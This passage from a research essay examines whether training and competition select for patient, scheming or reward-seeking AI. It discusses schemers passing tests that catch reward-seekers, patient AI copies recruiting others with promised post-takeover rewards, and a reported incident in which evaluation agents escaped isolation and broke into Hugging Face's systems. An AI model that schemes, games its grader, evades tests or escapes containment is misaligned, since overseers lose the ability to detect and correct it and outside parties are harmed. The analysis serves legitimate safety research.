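| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| None until the competition ends | 100% | 100% |

The same penalty applies to an AI that spends 1% a year on monuments to itself. Selection works against all present spending, but this matters especially for humans because living people need food, clean air and somewhere to live now. An AI could save for a thousand years and then create billions of happy people without helping anyone alive today. It could postpone some of the care that living people need by storing their minds and running them later as uploads, if the technology existed in time and people accepted it.

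The penalty can level off if human welfare costs a fixed sum each year, because that sum becomes a smaller burden as the AI grows richer. With a 5% return and a yearly bill equal to 1% of its initial wealth, the caring AI's wealth falls towards 80% of its rival's. With a 20% return, it falls only towards 95%. The caring AI would eventually run out of money only if the bill exceeded its initial yearly income.

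Food and medicine might have roughly fixed costs, but land and sunlight probably would not. If AI systems could use land for data centres or power plants, the land's value would rise as the AI economy grew, and leaving it to humans could cost the systems a constant share of their wealth. In the LessWrong discussion mentioned earlier, ryan_greenblatt gave an extreme example in which an all-out industrial race heats the planet until the oceans boil. Saving people would then require huge shelters, which an AI that gave humans only a millionth or a billionth of its concern might be unable to afford. He was fairly optimistic that the systems would coordinate before that happened.

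Humans who own something valuable might not need to rely on kindness. Forethought lists differences in time preference among the reasons for trade in an advanced economy, and suggests that trade could give patient groups control of the future much faster than saving would. A person with a discount rate of 5% a year is indifferent between a dollar now and $148 in a century. To an AI with a rate of 1%, the same $148 is worth about $55 today. The AI could therefore pay people generously now for their claims on the distant future and leave both sides satisfied, but later generations of humans would inherit very little. Humans would also need to still own those claims when AI systems want to buy them. Forethought expects much smaller gains from trade between groups that are all patient and always want more resources, so selection for patience could gradually remove the differences that make these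 deals attractive.

### How many generations come first

In the answer that began the discussion ryan_greenblatt joined, Eli Tyre asked how much natural selection AI systems would go through before they learned to coordinate well enough to escape it. Tyre argued that a lineage can compete in two ways. It can have adaptive values, wanting things that happen to make it spread, such as growth for its own sake. Or it can be rational and patient enough to do whatever best helps it spread in the service of some other goal. These are substitutes, because a lineage strong in one has less need of the other, but a lineage weak in both will lose.

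Tyre expects the earliest systems to be short-sighted and inconsistent, much as humans are. Selection would then act mainly on their values, and a system that cared about humans would act on that concern even when doing so put it at a disadvantage. Later systems could plan far enough ahead to postpone such sacrifices, and selection would act more on how well they planned. The fewer generations pass before patient planners appear, the less selection erodes any concern for humans that the early systems had.

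Suppose half of the early systems care about humans, and that caring makes their type 5% smaller in each generation than it would otherwise be. If patient planners appear after ten generations, the caring type holds 37% of the resources. After 50 generations it holds 7%, and after 100 it holds 0.6%. Once its members can postpone their spending, its share stops falling. This assumes that the concern for humans survives each new round of training. Tyre's argument depends on this assumption as much as the wider case for patience does.

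On this view, fast progress towards patience could be better for humans than slow progress, although it would also give AI systems a reason to seize power sooner. The concern for humans that survives selection may not help the people who are alive then. A patient AI that cares about humanity in general can keep up with its rivals by leaving existing people to fend for themselves and creating new people later, whereas one that cares about particular living people has to spend resources on their care while they are alive.

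## How training and deployment select among goals

Training does much to determine an AI's goals, and it also affects whether they survive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This process selects among the habits and motives that could control behaviour within a single model. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model to predict which of them end up in control.

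### From an action to influence in deployment

The basic unit is a cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI that affects its actions. A pattern can be as narrow as a habit of closing every open bracket. Some patterns are motives, which push the AI towards whatever actions it expects to bring about a certain result. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would act without it.

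Take a coding agent that a developer trains on thousands of programming tasks. The chain of causes runs as follows:

1. A pattern leads the agent to take an action, such as rewriting a function.
2. The action affects how many test cases the code passes, and what score it gets from a second AI that judges its quality.
3. The test results and the score add up to the reward.
4. The training algorithm strengthens the patterns that contributed to high-reward actions.
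5. The patterns that are strong when training ends have influence in deployment, when the developer puts the agent to real work.
6. That influence has later consequences, such as more power or more paperclips in a hundred years.

One can predict how a motive will fare by estimating how much the actions it leads to would strengthen it. Suppose a task has ten test cases, one of which mistakenly requires a wrong answer. An agent whose only goal is to write correct code passes nine, while three other kinds of agent can pass all ten.

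A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake, so it gives the answer that passes a mistaken test. A schemer does the same because it wants a later outcome that it is unlikely to get unless training leaves its motive in place. An agent with several narrower motives might want tests to pass, including mistaken ones, and want praise from the AI that judges its code. If developers use only a few grading methods, a handful of such motives can earn as much reward as fitness-seeking or scheming.

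These systems begin to behave differently in deployment. A fitness-seeker probably keeps doing whatever earns it reward or keeps it in use. A schemer tries to gain lasting power once it has a good chance of success. A patchwork's behavior depends on its parts, and it may carry on as it did in training.

The agent that wanted correct code has a disadvantage of one test in ten, but its motive may still survive training. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying cheats that would have earned more reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that a reward function can evaluate only the motivations a model's exploration brings up.

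### Why short episodes do not reward patience

An equation from evolutionary biology makes the argument more exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait, also holds for a model in training:

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

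Here $T$ is the average level of a trait across the model's outputs, $s$ is how strongly one output shows the trait, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. The covariance is the effect of selection. The second term, called transmission, measures changes in the outputs' own trait scores ($\Delta s$).

For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the selection term is $p(1-p)(\omega_1-\omega_0)$. Here $p$ is the share of outputs with the trait, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_0$ are the average factors for outputs with and without it. If 10% of outputs have the trait, and a training step makes those outputs 9% more likely and all others 1% less likely, the share rises to 10.9%.

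A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward, if it tends to occur in outputs that are rewarded. Soubki and colleagues simulated a simple system that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward function was the same in every run, but the trait became more common when it correlated positively with the quality of the action and less common when it correlated negatively. It could not spread if no action had it. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model during training.

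Now suppose the trait is that an output came from a motive concerned with the distant future. If patient and short-sighted motives lead to the same high-scoring code, a training step makes their outputs more likely by the same factor. The difference $\omega_1-\omega_0$ is then zero, so selection does not change the share of patient motives. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training pushes a model to optimise, so nothing that happens after the episode can give the patient motive an advantage. But the motive can easily lose reward during the episode, since a schemer might hold back effort on some tasks, or mistake a test for a real chance to escape and get caught.

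The discount factor in a reinforcement-learning algorithm affects patience only within an episode. Many algorithms reinforce an action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, each multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay. Even a factor of 1 would give no weight to anything after the episode ended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case every action has the same return.

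When selection is neutral, the outcome depends on other features of training, including how each step changes the model's internals. Redwood Research argues that a schemer needs extra reasoning to seek reward only while reward serves its distant goal. In training, reward always serves that goal, so the model never uses the exception, which may atrophy and leave a fitness-seeker. A fitness-seeker also saves time by skipping the extra reasoning.

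A counting argument, by contrast, favors scheming, because a great many long-term goals would lead to it, while there are comparatively few kinds of fitness-seeking. But the outcome also depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. If there were 1,000 possible long-term goals and training were 200 times less likely to produce any given one than to produce reward-seeking, schemers would be five times as likely as reward-seekers overall. If it were 10,000 times less likely, they would be a tenth as likely. Nobody has measured these probabilities.

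Even fitness-seekers differ in how far ahead their goals extend. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own reward in an isolated environment, knowing they may withdraw the AI if it accepts.

| Motive | What it cares about | Goal horizon | Response to an honest test it believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on the action | Rewards that follow a single action | Rest of the episode at most | Probably accepts |
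| Reward on the episode | The grader's score | End of the episode | Accepts |
| Influence in deployment | Controlling the AI's work | End of the deployment | Declines, to stay in use |
| Scheming | An outcome after deployment | Decades or more | Usually declines |

An episode can also be longer than it looks. Redwood Research defines it as all the actions that share a reward, and those actions may come from several conversations. If an AI regarded a whole deployment as one episode, seizing control of the reward could be its best strategy, even if it cared about nothing that happened after the episode.

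### Evidence that training favours pleasing the grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developer intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these goals by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behaved differently, the direction of the difference showed which authority the model followed.

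Most of the preferences were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The rival authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Rivals were needed because earlier attempts with one authority at a time had failed, as models took one authority's preference as a clue to what the others wanted. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured authority for all three.

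They then applied it to saved checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader trended upwards during the run, while its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. Another test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred.

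| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

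There are signs of the same thing outside OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the main experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, or o3's training may have been unusual in some other way, and one failed replication on a different model isn't enough to tell which.

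More varied training might explain a difference of this kind. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning should produce reasoning about reward, and when it should produce habits that earn reward without such reasoning. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 episodes, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A habit that works for only one kind is reinforced in 100 episodes, whereas reasoning about reward can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit is reinforced in only ten. In the toy model, reasoning about reward can start out much rarer than narrow habits and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

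Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework that describes quantitatively how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team verified it across several training pipelines and models. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

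Both a distant goal and an interest in reward can motivate good work on many kinds of task. If variety in tasks favours such general motives, it should help both schemers and fitness-seekers against patchworks, without favouring long horizons over short ones. The o3 results are also compatible with either motive, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something later. Their tests don't measure how the model weighs sooner rewards against later ones.

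### What could tip the balance

Developers' tests could favour patient AIs. Redwood Research expects reward-seekers to be fairly easy to notice at first, because an AI that cares only about the current episode has little reason to mind being caught later. By contrast, wanting to be in use next month gives an AI strong reason to behave well under inspection.

Suppose 100 training runs produce 75 reward-seekers, 20 models with the motives their developer intended, and five schemers. The developer discards every model that fails a test, and each test catches 90% of reward-seekers, 10% of schemers and none of the intended kind. After two tests, about 25 models remain: 20 of the intended kind, four schemers and one reward-seeker. Testing has cut the number of misaligned models from 80 to about five, but schemers have gone from 6% of them to more than 80%. If training had produced no models of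 the intended kind, most of the survivors would be schemers.

The figures depend on the second test being as good as the first. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. If developers train against a failed test instead of discarding the model, a reward-seeker might merely learn not to believe offers that sound like honest tests.

In 2023, Carlsmith raised the more direct possibility that developers, who want AI to do long-term work, may deliberately train for it. That demand has since become clearer. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the trend is towards models that can work on their own for longer, and OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. Training on longer tasks doesn't necessarily make a model care about the distant future. But if a model were scored after a month's work, its goal horizon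 would be a month rather than an hour, giving it much more time to acquire resources and use them.

A company can't wait ten years to find out whether a research decision was good, but it can reward an AI now for what looks like progress towards a distant result. This would remove much of the disadvantage of having a long-term goal, because an AI that wanted the distant result would score well, though an AI that wanted to impress the judge would score at least as well.

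The long-term goal would gain an advantage only if someone eventually saw the results and acted on them. Redwood Research worries that fitness-seekers do good work only where somebody might check it. If a developer compared models by how well their code worked a year later, models whose goal was good code might win, much as a slow starter can win in Harris's model. But a developer could make that comparison only once a year, while reinforcement learning might adjust the model thousands of times between comparisons.

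The account so far leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own goals. Mallen considers reflection one of the most important omissions from the behavioural selection model, and says it might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons to expect fitness-seeking to change under reflection. First, if an AI has even a weak long-term goal alongside its short-term ones, the long-term goal gives it a reason to shape its future motives, which a wish for immediate reward does not. Second, concepts such as reward fit some situations badly, so it is unclear what a reward-seeker would want if it fully controlled the reward process or was deciding what to do with the stars.

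Success could also lengthen an AI's horizon. An AI that wants influence in deployment may, once deployed, have little more to gain in the near term, so a slight concern for its later influence starts to affect more of its decisions. Redwood Research is unsure of these arguments for longer horizons. Changing an AI's motives also has immediate effects, such as on how well it performs tomorrow, so an AI with short-term motives has reason to care about those changes too.

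### How goals could spread after release

One running copy of a model could reflect on its goals and adopt an ambitious long-term one. That goal could then spread to other copies, a risk Redwood Research warns about. A copy might also acquire such a goal by chance, or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. A copy that had covered up a mistake might need ever larger deceptions to keep it hidden. A reward-seeker might find strong evidence that nobody was training it any more, and start to wonder what it wanted instead.

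A very rare event becomes likely with enough attempts. If one task in a million led to a long-horizon goal, and copies of the model did a million tasks a day, there would be a 63% chance of it happening at least once on any given day and a 99.9% chance within a week.

How many times a goal must arise before it takes hold depends on how well it spreads. If each copy that adopts the goal passes it on to 0.8 others on average, the goal reaches an average of about five copies, including the first, and then dies out. If each passes it on to 1.5 others on average, the number of copies with the goal tends to grow. But if transmissions are random and independent, the goal still has about a 42% chance of dying out while few copies have it, so it would have to arise about twice, on average, to take hold.

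Short-sighted copies may be unlikely to adopt a long-term goal. A reward-seeking copy would report another copy's plans if reporting earned it reward, because the two have no common aim. But a patient copy might not need the others to share its goal. It could promise them a high reward for their help, to be given once it was in control. Redwood Research points out that keeping this promise would take very few resources, so it might be credible if a takeover looked feasible. A patient minority could then direct the work of a short-sighted majority, in a trade that resembles buying people's claims on the distant future. The delay is the weak point, because an AI that cared only about an episode ending this afternoon would have little use for a reward next year, unless that reward could still count towards the episode.

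Redwood Research ranks this kind of spread first among the routes to an immediate catastrophe, but only "among implausible options". Its example of traits spreading in practice is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, which for a time often referred to itself as Mecha-Hitler. xAI blamed a software change, live for about 16 hours in July 2025, that had made the bot susceptible to the content of users' posts. On that account, the bot picked up a way of talking from text it read before replying. This is good evidence that traits can spread through such text, but weak evidence for the rest of the argument, because the persona required no aim beyond the next reply and xAI could end the episode by changing the software.

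A far more serious case occurred in 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined a break-in at Hugging Face. In *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, Brinsa (2026) describes the evaluation as a test of cyber capabilities for which OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual restrictions. The test was supposed to be isolated, but the AI got out and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Brinsa stresses that the models had not spontaneously developed a political agenda.

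Many agents could have joined in without any goal passing between them, because copies with the same training and the same task will often settle on the same plan independently. Showing that a goal had spread would require evidence that agents joined more often after reading messages or notes from agents that had already joined. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, and combining records like these with OpenAI's might make that comparison possible.

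The agents also directed much of their effort at the system that graded them, which looks more like fitness-seeking than scheming. A high score on the evaluation is a short-term aim, and it was enough to lead hundreds of agents to break into another company's systems. An agent with a longer horizon might have stayed out, since developers were likely to discover the break-in and that would have put its future deployment at risk.

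## Experiments on patience and success in AI agents

Selection can favour patient AI agents only if agents differ in patience and the patient ones do better. Researchers mostly look for differences by offering language models a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered $1,000 immediately or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A model that valued $2,000 in two years as much as $1,000 now would give money two years away half the weight of money today.

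The weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbolic curve,

$$w(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

where $t$ is the delay and $k$ sets how steeply the weight falls. A curve with a constant discount factor, like those in the economic models, fitted poorly. Among models that gave consistent answers, larger ones tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays. But the weight depends on $k$ as well as on the shape of the curve. If $k$ is 0.1 a year, money five years away keeps 67% of its value, and if $k$ is 2 it keeps 9%.

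A hyperbolic discounter can also change its mind. With a $k$ of 0.5 a year, an agent would rather have $1,300 in six years than $1,000 in five. After five years, it would rather take the $1,000 than wait another year for the $1,300. An AI with such preferences might plan to save the money and then spend it instead.

### How patient the models are

*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, and calculated the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a further test of six models, giving the user one of 36 names made almost no difference, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. If two owners with logarithmic utility had the highest and lowest of the 16 rates as their discount rates, the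 owner with the lower rate would go from 1% of their combined wealth to half in about 60 years.

These figures may reflect market interest rates and practical concerns rather than the models' own discount rates. If banks lend and borrow at 5%, $108 in a year is better than $100 now for patient and impatient people alike, since someone who wants to spend today can borrow about $103 against it. A model that gives a user good financial advice will therefore choose according to market interest rates, whatever its own preferences. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 11.3%, was especially impatient over a delay of one month, which would make sense if it allowed for the trouble of arranging a later payment.

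Other tests produce very different levels of patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, on which people's discount rate $k$ is about 0.013 a day. The models' rates were three to eight times lower. At these rates, a reward a year away keeps 17% of its value for people and 39 to 63% for the models, whereas the interest rates in *EconEvals* imply 89 to 96%. The tests used different models and sums of money, but the gap is large enough to suggest that measured patience depends strongly on the question asked.

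In *Artificial Finance* (2025), seven models ranked near the patient end of a list that included people from 53 countries. Four had discount factors above 1, which would mean they valued money more the later it arrived. That is hard to take as a real preference, since such an agent would postpone payment forever.

How patient a model appears also depends on how the question is worded. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) tested the choices of OpenAI's GPT models in 22 languages and found more patience in languages whose grammar doesn't require speakers to mark the future. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged thinking about the future, and were also future-oriented when deciding as an AI. In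 experiments by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Some models have no consistent time preference to measure. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found the models available at the time much more irrational than rational about delays. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, were not reliably more willing to wait when the reward for waiting was larger. That paper included small open models such as Qwen3-4B, which may be why its results look worse than those of *EconEvals*.

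A test of Qwen3-4B by Rios-Sialer and colleagues supports this explanation. They offered the model $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. The model picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only frontier ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. An observer who saw only Qwen3-4B's choices could mistake its failure to apply the deadline for patience.

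It is unclear whether the choices models state predict how they act. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave the answer they had ranked highest to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. This compares one statement with another, and neither has consequences. *EconEvals* leaves open whether its interest rates carry over to other settings. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) comes closer to observing behavior. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiments, in which children could have a better treat if they waited, and tracks minute by minute how long models wait in the presence of other agents. But the treat is simulated, so a model that waits gives up nothing it could otherwise have used.

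### Whether far-sighted agents do better

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that AI with long-term goals would have little advantage. They thought its relevant rivals were people with short-horizon AI tools, not people on their own. If a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competed against a firm run entirely by AI, both would have excellent code and designs, so the second could win only through better long-term strategy. Barak and Edelman doubt that strategy can get much better, because economies and societies are chaotic, and beyond some point even the most sophisticated forecast is no more accurate than a simple rule of thumb.

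In chaotic systems, extra skill improves long-range forecasts very little. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Barak and Edelman also pointed out that men who became engineers, lawyers or doctors scored higher on Swedish army tests than those who became chief executives or politicians. Christiano thought this was the weakest part of their case. Chief executives are still quite clever, their success depends on experience and on abilities the tests don't measure, and firms don't always choose the best candidate.

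The argument from chaos concerns planning ability more than patience. An owner who reinvests a steady return for a century doesn't need to forecast much. Vanessa Kosoy raised a related objection that resources and technology accumulate without a nearby limit, unlike the bounded systems that chaos theory describes. Barak and Edelman replied that simple rules best capture the predictable part of the future. Reinvesting is a simple rule, so their reply doesn't weaken the case for patience. It does mean that a patient person with ordinary AI tools could follow the rule as well as a far-sighted AI could.

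Christiano agreed that AI would be strongest at short, well-defined tasks, and thought that relying on such tasks could delay the danger significantly, though not forever. His main reply was that an AI could develop long-term goals even if nobody wanted it for long-term planning. Suppose a business trains an AI on what happens in the first hour after its code goes live. Good, honest code earns a high score, but so does code that hides errors or fakes user reports. When the business discovers the tampering weeks later, it trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that no one will notice later.

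An AI that has learned the latter cares about what people will find weeks from now. Selection would then favour a minority with long-term goals over systems that tamper at every opportunity, as with the tests that catch reward-seekers but miss schemers. Christiano roughly guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a serious problem under methods like those of 2022. However, this pressure lengthens horizons only up to the period that the checks cover.

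Another participant in the discussion objected that the tampering would have to be almost perfectly hidden, since businesses would stop using a training method that kept costing them money. Barak proposed dividing the work among separately trained systems with simple targets, such as a website's response time, and having some of them check the others. Christiano favoured trying this but thought it unclear how far it would work. He compared it to people with no software expertise overseeing senior engineers who care only about looking good that day.

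*EconEvals* also ran eight of its models through simulated business tasks lasting 100 periods, which allows a crude check of whether patient models perform better. In the scheduling task, a model repeatedly assigns workers to jobs and must learn preferences from complaints.

| Model | Implied annual interest rate | Score on hard scheduling tasks (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 19.8 |
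| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 86.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 36.3 |

The rank correlation between the interest rate and the score is 0.14, which for eight models is indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the two least patient models, was also the best at buying supplies and setting prices. Differences in general ability probably outweigh any effect of patience here, and the scheduling task gives an agent nothing to save. The buying task involves something like investment, since an agent can use a period to test whether an unfamiliar plan is better. Newer reasoning models explored more, but exploration had no clear relationship with the score.

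A fair test would vary patience within a single model without changing its abilities. The experiment with simulated foragers that learned to farm came close to this, but the foragers were simple learners and had no rivals selected for a different time horizon.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks in 400 scenarios, changed the agents' goals, and measured scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. The agents schemed in 22 to 32% of runs with no added goal and in 74 to 81% with an explicit long-term goal. But the added goals came from a list of power-seeking motives such as self-preservation. In one scenario, a security auditor's long-term goal was to gain lasting access to a bank's systems and make itself hard to replace. The increase could therefore be due to how long-term the goals were or to their content. Separating the two would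 require testing long-term goals unrelated to power, such as keeping a program easy to maintain for ten years, and power-seeking goals that end the same day.

The measurement has problems too. Pursuing a misaligned goal is half of the definition of scheming, and the instructions gave the agents such a goal. When Ruan and colleagues checked their automatic monitor against human judgments, it missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83%. This combination is possible only if the monitor flagged every run in the sample, so the check doesn't show that it can identify runs without scheming.

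### A farming game with evolving principles

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, lets a whole population of AI agents evolve. The agents manage 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each has a constitution, a list of up to ten written principles that is also its only memory. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes every decision by reading the constitution of the farm concerned. A round goes as follows:

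1. Each agent chooses between two kinds of seed. The yields differ from farm to farm, so agents have to learn them, and rotten seeds yield nothing.
2. Barley and hops farms meet in random pairs, read each other's constitutions and decide whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer. If either refuses, they get nothing.
3. Each agent decides how much of its beer to give to humans, in steps of 10%, and invests the rest in expansion.
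4. Each constitution has a 25% chance that the model rewrites one of its ten slots from scratch, on the basis of the latest round alone. The model then revises the whole list, adding lessons about seeds and merging principles to save space.
5. Forty farms close, and new ones replace them. An agent's chance of winning each new farm is proportional to what it invested, and the new farm inherits its constitution.

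In Chassang's model, humans have no control over the farms, and an agent gains nothing by giving humans beer. In Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, people restore the systems that help them. Chassang's agents lose influence whenever they share. An agent that gives away half its beer is half as likely to win a new farm as an equally productive selfish agent. If one selfish farm started among 99 that gave away half their beer, selfish farms would, on average, make up more than half of the population after about 15 rounds.

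Chassang started populations with four different constitutions and ran each for 100 rounds, ten times over:

- Altruists return at least half their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- Altruistic enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers additionally refuse farms that don't choose their own partners in the same way.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers return half if their partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise. They apply all the trading rules only if farms returned more than 40% of their beer on average in the last round. Otherwise, they require only that a partner return something.

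| | Altruists | Altruistic enforcers | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic norm enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer that went to humans | 14% | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Total beer for humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Total beer invested in expansion | 14,645 | 12,376 | 9,562 | 8,828 |
| Trades that succeeded | 99% | 92% | 76% | 77% |

Sharing faded quickly among the altruists. It lasted longer among altruistic enforcers but fell to a similar level. Among norm enforcers it lasted longer still, then fell more steeply. In the last 20 rounds, populations that had started with any of these three constitutions returned only about 6% of their beer on average. Pragmatic enforcers shared more than the other two kinds of enforcer throughout, although their sharing also declined. The agents rarely became purely selfish. More often, their commitment to humans weakened, became conditional, or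 was replaced by notes about seeds.

When Chassang used two other models, the pragmatic constitution again came first and the altruist one last. The order of the middle two is less certain. In the main experiment, norm enforcers gave humans barely more beer than altruistic enforcers did, because norm enforcers turned down so many productive trades, and in one variant they did worse.

### Why the pragmatic enforcers did best

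Refusing to trade with selfish farms protects sharing only while the refusers are in the majority. Suppose norm enforcers give away a fraction $s$ of their beer and selfish farms make up a fraction $u$ of the population. Neither type can trade with the other, so a selfish farm can invest an average of $u$ and an enforcer $(1-s)(1-u)$. These are equal when

$$u=\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If enforcers share half their beer, selfish farms gain the upper hand as soon as they exceed a third of the population. Enforcers need more than two-thirds to win it back. A few selfish newcomers therefore die out, but if mutations keep arriving, the population will eventually cross the threshold in the selfish direction far more often than in the other. With $N$ farms and very rare mutations, enforcers' long-run share is

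$$\frac{(1-s)^{N-1}}{1+(1-s)^{N-1}}$$

which is 0.2% for only ten farms.

The simpler rules fail even sooner. If every farm shares and refuses selfish partners, but none checks whether others refuse them too, a farm can stop refusing them without penalty. Once enough farms do this, selfish farms can find partners again.

A pragmatic enforcer avoids the disadvantage of being in the minority. In Chassang's theoretical version, it trades with everyone and gives away nothing while its type is rare, so it grows as fast as a selfish farm. It refuses selfish partners only once its type is in the majority, and shares only once its type is common enough that sharing doesn't put it behind. If it will eventually share half, its type must first make up at least two-thirds of the population. Because it is never behind, a population with rare mutations consists entirely of pragmatic farms at least half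 the time. A patient altruist that waited to be generous until it was safe would behave much like this, although the pragmatic farms simply follow a rule.

However, the theory does not fully explain the simulation. With 100 farms and half the beer shared, Chassang's formulas give a single selfish newcomer about four chances in a billion billion of taking over from norm enforcers. A collapse within 100 rounds must come from frequent mutations, which the simulation had. Each slot had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten per round, so rewriting alone would have erased the original sharing rule from about 92% of constitutions by the end. If farms that lost the rule gave nothing, humans would have received about 18% of the beer over the whole run and 5% in the last 20 rounds, even without selection.

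The altruists' actual figures, 14% and about 6%, are close to these. The comparison is rough because many rewritten constitutions kept some sharing, but it suggests that random loss of the rule may account for much of the decline. A control run that assigned new farms at random would show how much selection contributed. The differences between the four populations are better evidence that rules about trading partners matter, since constitutions were rewritten at the same rate in all four.

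Chassang compares this evolution to the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents shared ideas on a message board without making full copies of themselves. About ten hours after the board appeared, a new agent adopted the founding agent's mistaken belief about how the task was scored, then began organising hundreds of others. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. Another saw what was happening on the board, judged it unethical and refused to take part. What agents read affected some decisions to join, but a few quotations aren't enough to tell how often.

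### Separating patience from reinvestment

The farming game tests whether a population drifts towards reinvestment. Patience could produce this drift, but so could other motives. An agent might invest everything because it wanted more farms next round, because its constitution contained a rule about growth, or because it wanted humans to have as much beer as possible in round 100. All three motives would lead to the same behaviour until round 100. The number of farms is also fixed, so investment only moves farms from one agent to another, whereas saving in the economic models can make the whole economy richer.

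To separate patience from a habit of reinvesting, an experiment would need to give agents different horizons and let them decide how much to invest. Their constitutions could state how much weight to give beer in later rounds, without mentioning investment. Current models could probably follow this instruction. *EconEvals* told 15 models to use a particular interest rate, and each chose correctly at least 94% of the time. The experimenters would then change the conditions so that a patient agent should stop investing.

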